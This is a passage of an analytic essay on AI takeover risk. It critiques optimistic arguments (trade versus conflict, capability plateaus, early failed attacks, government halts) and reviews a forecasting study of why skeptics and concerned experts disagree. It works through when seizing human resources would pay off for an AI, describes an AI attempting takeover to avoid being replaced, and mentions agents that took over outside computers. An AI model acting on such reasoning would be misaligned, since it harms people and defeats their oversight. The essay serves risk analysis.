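Both comparisons work best if AI stays only moderately ahead of us for a long time. A corporation is made of people, so it can't double its intelligence in a month or copy its best employee a million times. An AI company might do both during a fast takeoff, and the result would be more like a second society than a single genius. Grace agrees that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over, but she considers it an open question how much AI thinking there will be and how fast it will grow.

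An AI that could take over might decide that it wasn't worth the trouble. Grace uses herself as an example. She would like some good romance, and ruling the universe would probably help her find it, but it would take so much effort that she never considers it. An AI with fairly modest aims might similarly do better by selling its work and buying what it needed. This reasoning applies to any AI that has aims and can keep an agreement, whether or not it learned from human text.

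The argument that an AI would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them depends on people having something worth buying. Suppose trade with people adds 20% to what an AI could produce alone. Seizing their land and power stations would add 30%, but the war would destroy 25%, so fighting would gain it only 5%. If the AI later becomes so capable that human goods add just 1% and a war would destroy only 5%, trade would gain it 1% and fighting 25%. A slow takeoff could end the same way, but people would have years to see it coming. In a fast takeoff, fighting might become more profitable than trade within months.

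The argument from trade also conflicts with another of Grace's reassurances, that AI systems may gain power slowly because their owners will keep whatever they earn. An AI that neither owns nor earns anything doesn't benefit from trade, so it has less to lose by fighting.

### Arguments that only seem to survive

AI capabilities might level off before they become dangerous. Thorstad cites Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that machines can't become that capable. Cappelen and colleagues list a technical plateau as one of their four ways to survive. This reason for optimism looks entirely separate from the others, since it requires no view about alignment, early failures or the speed of adoption.

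If AI levels off before getting far beyond people, there will be no takeoff of any speed. A fast takeoff therefore assumes that AI doesn't level off, so the plateau argument can't apply in that case. The argument is a reason to accept the gradual-progress premise, and it can't be counted again alongside arguments that rely on that premise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of a plateau, and a 50% chance of a fast takeoff if there isn't one. The overall chance of a fast takeoff is then 30%. If they later cut this to 18% because there might be a plateau, they have counted the possibility of a plateau twice.

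Grace's doubts about rapid self-improvement also belong here. She points out that technology has always helped people improve technology, and that such feedback can be slow. This is a fair reason to doubt that takeoff will be fast, but it gives no reason for optimism if takeoff is fast anyway.

Some versions of the plateau argument apply only to language models. LeCun is already working on a replacement for them, and if he succeeded, the plateau would only have delayed progress. A barrier that stopped every kind of AI would be much more reassuring, but it is harder to see why it should lie just above the human level. In chess, computers went from roughly amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997, and they have kept improving since. The AI Futures Project likewise denies that there are strict speed limits on AI progress or that superintelligence is impossible.

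Another hope is that misaligned AI will attack too early to succeed. An AI whose developers are about to replace it may try to take over even with poor odds, and its failure would frighten people into much stricter safety measures. Since nearly every AI would be too weak to succeed, people might see many failed attempts before a dangerous one. Takeoff speed isn't part of this argument, but a fast takeoff would leave little time for failed attempts or for learning from them.

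Governments might also halt AI development in time. A halt that began before takeoff would work no matter how fast the takeoff would have been. But governments need a reason to act, most likely a frightening event. Suppose they take eighteen months after that event to agree on a halt and enforce it. If takeoff lasts six months, the event has to come at least a year before takeoff begins, or the halt will come after superintelligence. So without a slow takeoff, this argument relies more heavily on early warnings. The warnings of 2026 had produced a voluntary accord and some promised laws by the end of November.

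Optimists can reply that frightened governments act much faster than that. In early 2020, many closed schools and borders within weeks. But those closures were temporary, and each country could impose them on its own. A halt to AI would have to cover every country able to build superintelligence and last until somebody knew how to align it.

A halt would also be easier to enforce against today's AI than against a new kind. Training a leading language model takes enormous data centres, which inspectors can find and governments can switch off. If someone discovered a method that needed a thousandth of the computing power, the halt might have to cover machines in ordinary offices and universities.

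## Studies of why skeptics give low risk estimates

People who publish arguments for optimism may not be typical of those who think the risk is low, so researchers have to ask other skeptics which premises they rely on. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, brought together people who disagreed sharply about AI and asked them to work out why.

The study came after a forecasting tournament that the Institute ran from June to October 2022. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about near-term AI progress, but neither persuaded the other much about extinction. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't taken in the case for worrying.

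### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, in which 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

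The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. They also estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

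The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this slight convergence came from the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap that remained. When the organisers asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, their lists largely matched. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the skeptics summarised the case for worrying, they left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

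The definition of catastrophe may also make the skeptics seem less worried than they are. It excludes futures in which billions of people survive but permanently lose control to AI, so the skeptics' 0.1% is not their estimate for AI catastrophe in the broader sense. The median skeptic gave a higher estimate, 1%, for a slightly less extreme outcome, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant gave 32%.

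Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a version of the study in the journal Risk Analysis, under the title *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The two versions count as one piece of evidence.

### Why one question closes so little of the gap

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Nearly all were about events before 2030. From about 250 ideas, the organisers selected 33 for ten-minute forecasts and developed four into questions that took about an hour each.

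They scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The share of her uncertainty that the answer would remove is

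1 − [p × H(a) + (1 − p) × H(b)] / H(q).

Here q is her present estimate, p is the chance that the answer is yes, and a and b are her estimates after a yes and after a no. H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) measures uncertainty, which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and greatest when x is 0.5. For Alice, the share is about 2%.

That was close to the score of the concerned group's best questions about events before 2030, though a question about very fast economic growth by 2070 scored about 9%. The median concerned participant's most informative 2030 question removed about 5% of the uncertainty, and the median skeptic's removed nearly 10%.

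The organisers also measured how much the answer to a question would narrow the disagreement between two people. The question that would narrow it most was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The typical pair were Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
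|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The organisers combined these estimates into about 22%. A simple average of the last two gaps would put Blake and Yael about 21.7 points apart, a point closer than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger fall of 1.2 points, or about 5%, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

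The effect is small because Blake and Yael both think the finding is unlikely, and because it would widen the gap between them. They come closer only if METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR found these abilities, but gave this finding only a 1% chance.

Skeptics can expect to change their estimates little without being stubborn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or above, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. Two people who disagree a lot are also unlikely to find one probable event that would settle the matter, because they would have to disagree sharply about how likely the event was or what it meant.

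The 5% figure also leaves out a lot of variation between pairs. For another pair, Flint and Riley, the same question would remove 23% of the disagreement, and it would make a few pairs disagree more.

More importantly, the study didn't measure how the questions were correlated, so the combined effect of several answers is unknown. Suppose ten questions would each close 5% of the gap on its own. If each closed 5% of whatever gap the others left, together they would close about 40%. But if all ten were signs of the same underlying fact, such as whether AI tends to seek power, the last nine might add almost nothing to the first. Several surprising events together might also move a skeptic much more than any one would alone.

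### Centuries between powerful AI and AI in charge

The groups largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450, while three of the 11 skeptics said never.

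These answers provide some of the evidence Cotra lacked for her guess that many people who are relaxed about AI expect AGI fairly soon but little change afterwards. The typical skeptic expected more than three centuries to pass between AI becoming better than people at nearly all intellectual work and AI having as much power over humans as humans have over other species.

Skeptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. The last few percent of tasks might include important ones that still needed people, as has happened with self-driving cars. AI would also need good robots to gain power over physical resources. It might run out of useful training data. Two skeptics said they would change their minds about its progress if it could learn from sensory experience as people do. People might also decide not to use AI widely, or find it too expensive.

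The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes. These were human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

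The skeptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises the last row because most people don't expect skeptics to see a real chance of disaster within a thousand years. The first row is just as striking, because the median skeptic thought a bad outcome before 2100 was more than 60 times as likely as an existential catastrophe. Part of the difference comes from misuse. Skeptics gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure.

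The two groups therefore disagreed more about when AI would do great harm than about whether it ever would. If skeptics expect little harm this century mainly because they think change takes a long time, a fast takeoff should bring forward much of the risk they expect later.

### Whether the skeptics' reasons depend on slow change

All four optimistic arguments came up in the study. Skeptics expected adoption to be slow. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. One skeptic thought AI would pick up human values because developers would train it on human data. Others thought that other AI systems might help control a dangerous one, or that people would react once AI started causing harm. Concerned participants also listed trial and error among the skeptics' best arguments.

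Several of these reasons depended on slow or gradual change. One skeptic would have judged the risk very differently for the 22nd century or later, because it would take time to build AGI, more time for it to become misaligned, and a long time for it to try to kill everyone. A fast enough takeoff could shorten all three delays. A concerned participant said that if AI improved smoothly, a superintelligence would face many systems nearly as capable, which might have reasons to uphold the existing order.

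Rosenberg and colleagues write that skeptics were "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants instead started from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when many large mammals died out after humans reached new continents.

But speed was only one of four sources of disagreement the study identified. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to danger. A slow takeoff would make it easier for society to respond well, but it would have much less effect on which goals AI develops.

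The four hour-long questions roughly test how much the low estimates depend on slow change, because participants had to suppose that something surprising had happened and then estimate the risk again. Their initial median estimates were 0.10% and 25%.

| Event | Chance of it: skeptics | Chance of it: concerned | Risk if it happens: skeptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output grows over 15% in a year by 2070 | 2% | 43% | 0.50% | 26% |
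| Testers find AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown by 2030 | 1% | 25% | 1.00% | 25% |
| AI causes two disasters by 2030, the second much larger | 0.25% | 5% | 1.30% | 17% |
| The US adopts at least 5 of 12 proposed AI policies by 2030 | 50% | 36% | 0.10% | 18% |

Very fast growth would raise the median skeptic's risk estimate fivefold, so the skeptics' optimism depends partly on slow change. But the estimate would still be only 0.5%, which suggests that much of their optimism has other grounds. Evidence that AI was dangerous would affect them more than evidence that it was transforming the economy.

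This is a weaker test than supposing a fast takeoff. An economy could grow by 15% a year without anything close to superintelligence, and some participants took such growth as a sign that people had AI under control. Of all 22 participants, ten thought growth that fast would mean higher risk, eight thought it would mean lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference.

The answers were also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two disasters, their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some may have reasoned that if survivable disasters happened, people would have a warning.

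Many skeptics also gave low estimates because they thought a long series of things would have to go wrong. Multiplying separately estimated chances for each step gives too low a figure if one step makes the next more likely, as it might in an AI takeover. Skeptics avoid this mistake if they estimate each step's chance assuming the earlier steps have happened. One skeptic mentioned "conditional steps", but we can't tell from the study how many made their estimates this way.

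Skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggests that concerned people use such arguments because they are predicting something unprecedented, while skeptics can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another replies that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. The reply is reasonable, but most evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years, so we can infer little from it about anyone's ability to forecast AI in 2100.

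These results describe 11 skeptics whom the organisers chose for their very low estimates. The reasons people give may also not be the ones that produced their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that personality, profession and social incentives may also matter. A superforecaster might arrive at 0.1% from how rarely civilisations collapse, without relying on any of the four arguments. Finding a flaw that the arguments share would then give that person little reason to change their mind.

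### Whether skeptics change their minds

By late 2026, some of these forecasts could be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

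That error gives the skeptics little reason to change their estimates, because few of them based those estimates on AI being bad at mathematics. In 2023 they gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of several famous unsolved problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure. If AI solved one, the median skeptic would put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%. Christiano, by contrast, became much more worried in 2026, partly because of AI's progress in mathematics.

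One of the 2030 questions was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after the system sought power in one of several ways, including hacking on its own initiative. The median skeptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%. It has arguably happened already, because OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, though this depends on whether locking a model away counts as disabling it.

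Yet the median skeptic had also said that such an event would bring their estimate of the risk to only 0.2%. A skeptic who changed their estimate exactly as forecast would still seem unmoved to almost everyone else. The median concerned participant's estimate would go to 30%, so the gap between the groups would grow.

The intrusion is weaker evidence on the question about copying, resources and shutdown, because Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents after they took over other companies' computers. The question's wording may also make a yes unlikely. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others for the largest models, which need specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers. The incidents of 2026 also fell far short of the disasters in the study, the smaller of which had to kill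 10,000 people or cause $1 billion of damage within three days.

People may not accurately predict how they will react to new events. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several lowered them within weeks when governments began paying attention. Skeptics might likewise react more strongly to a real attack than they had predicted, or find reasons to dismiss it. Asking the same 11 people again would help settle this.

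The skeptics and the concerned group differed in whose opinions would most inform their own. Among the questions about events by 2030, the most informative for the median skeptic was whether the median superforecaster would by then put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, would halve their estimates. The alignment researchers' change of mind would make no difference to the median skeptic.
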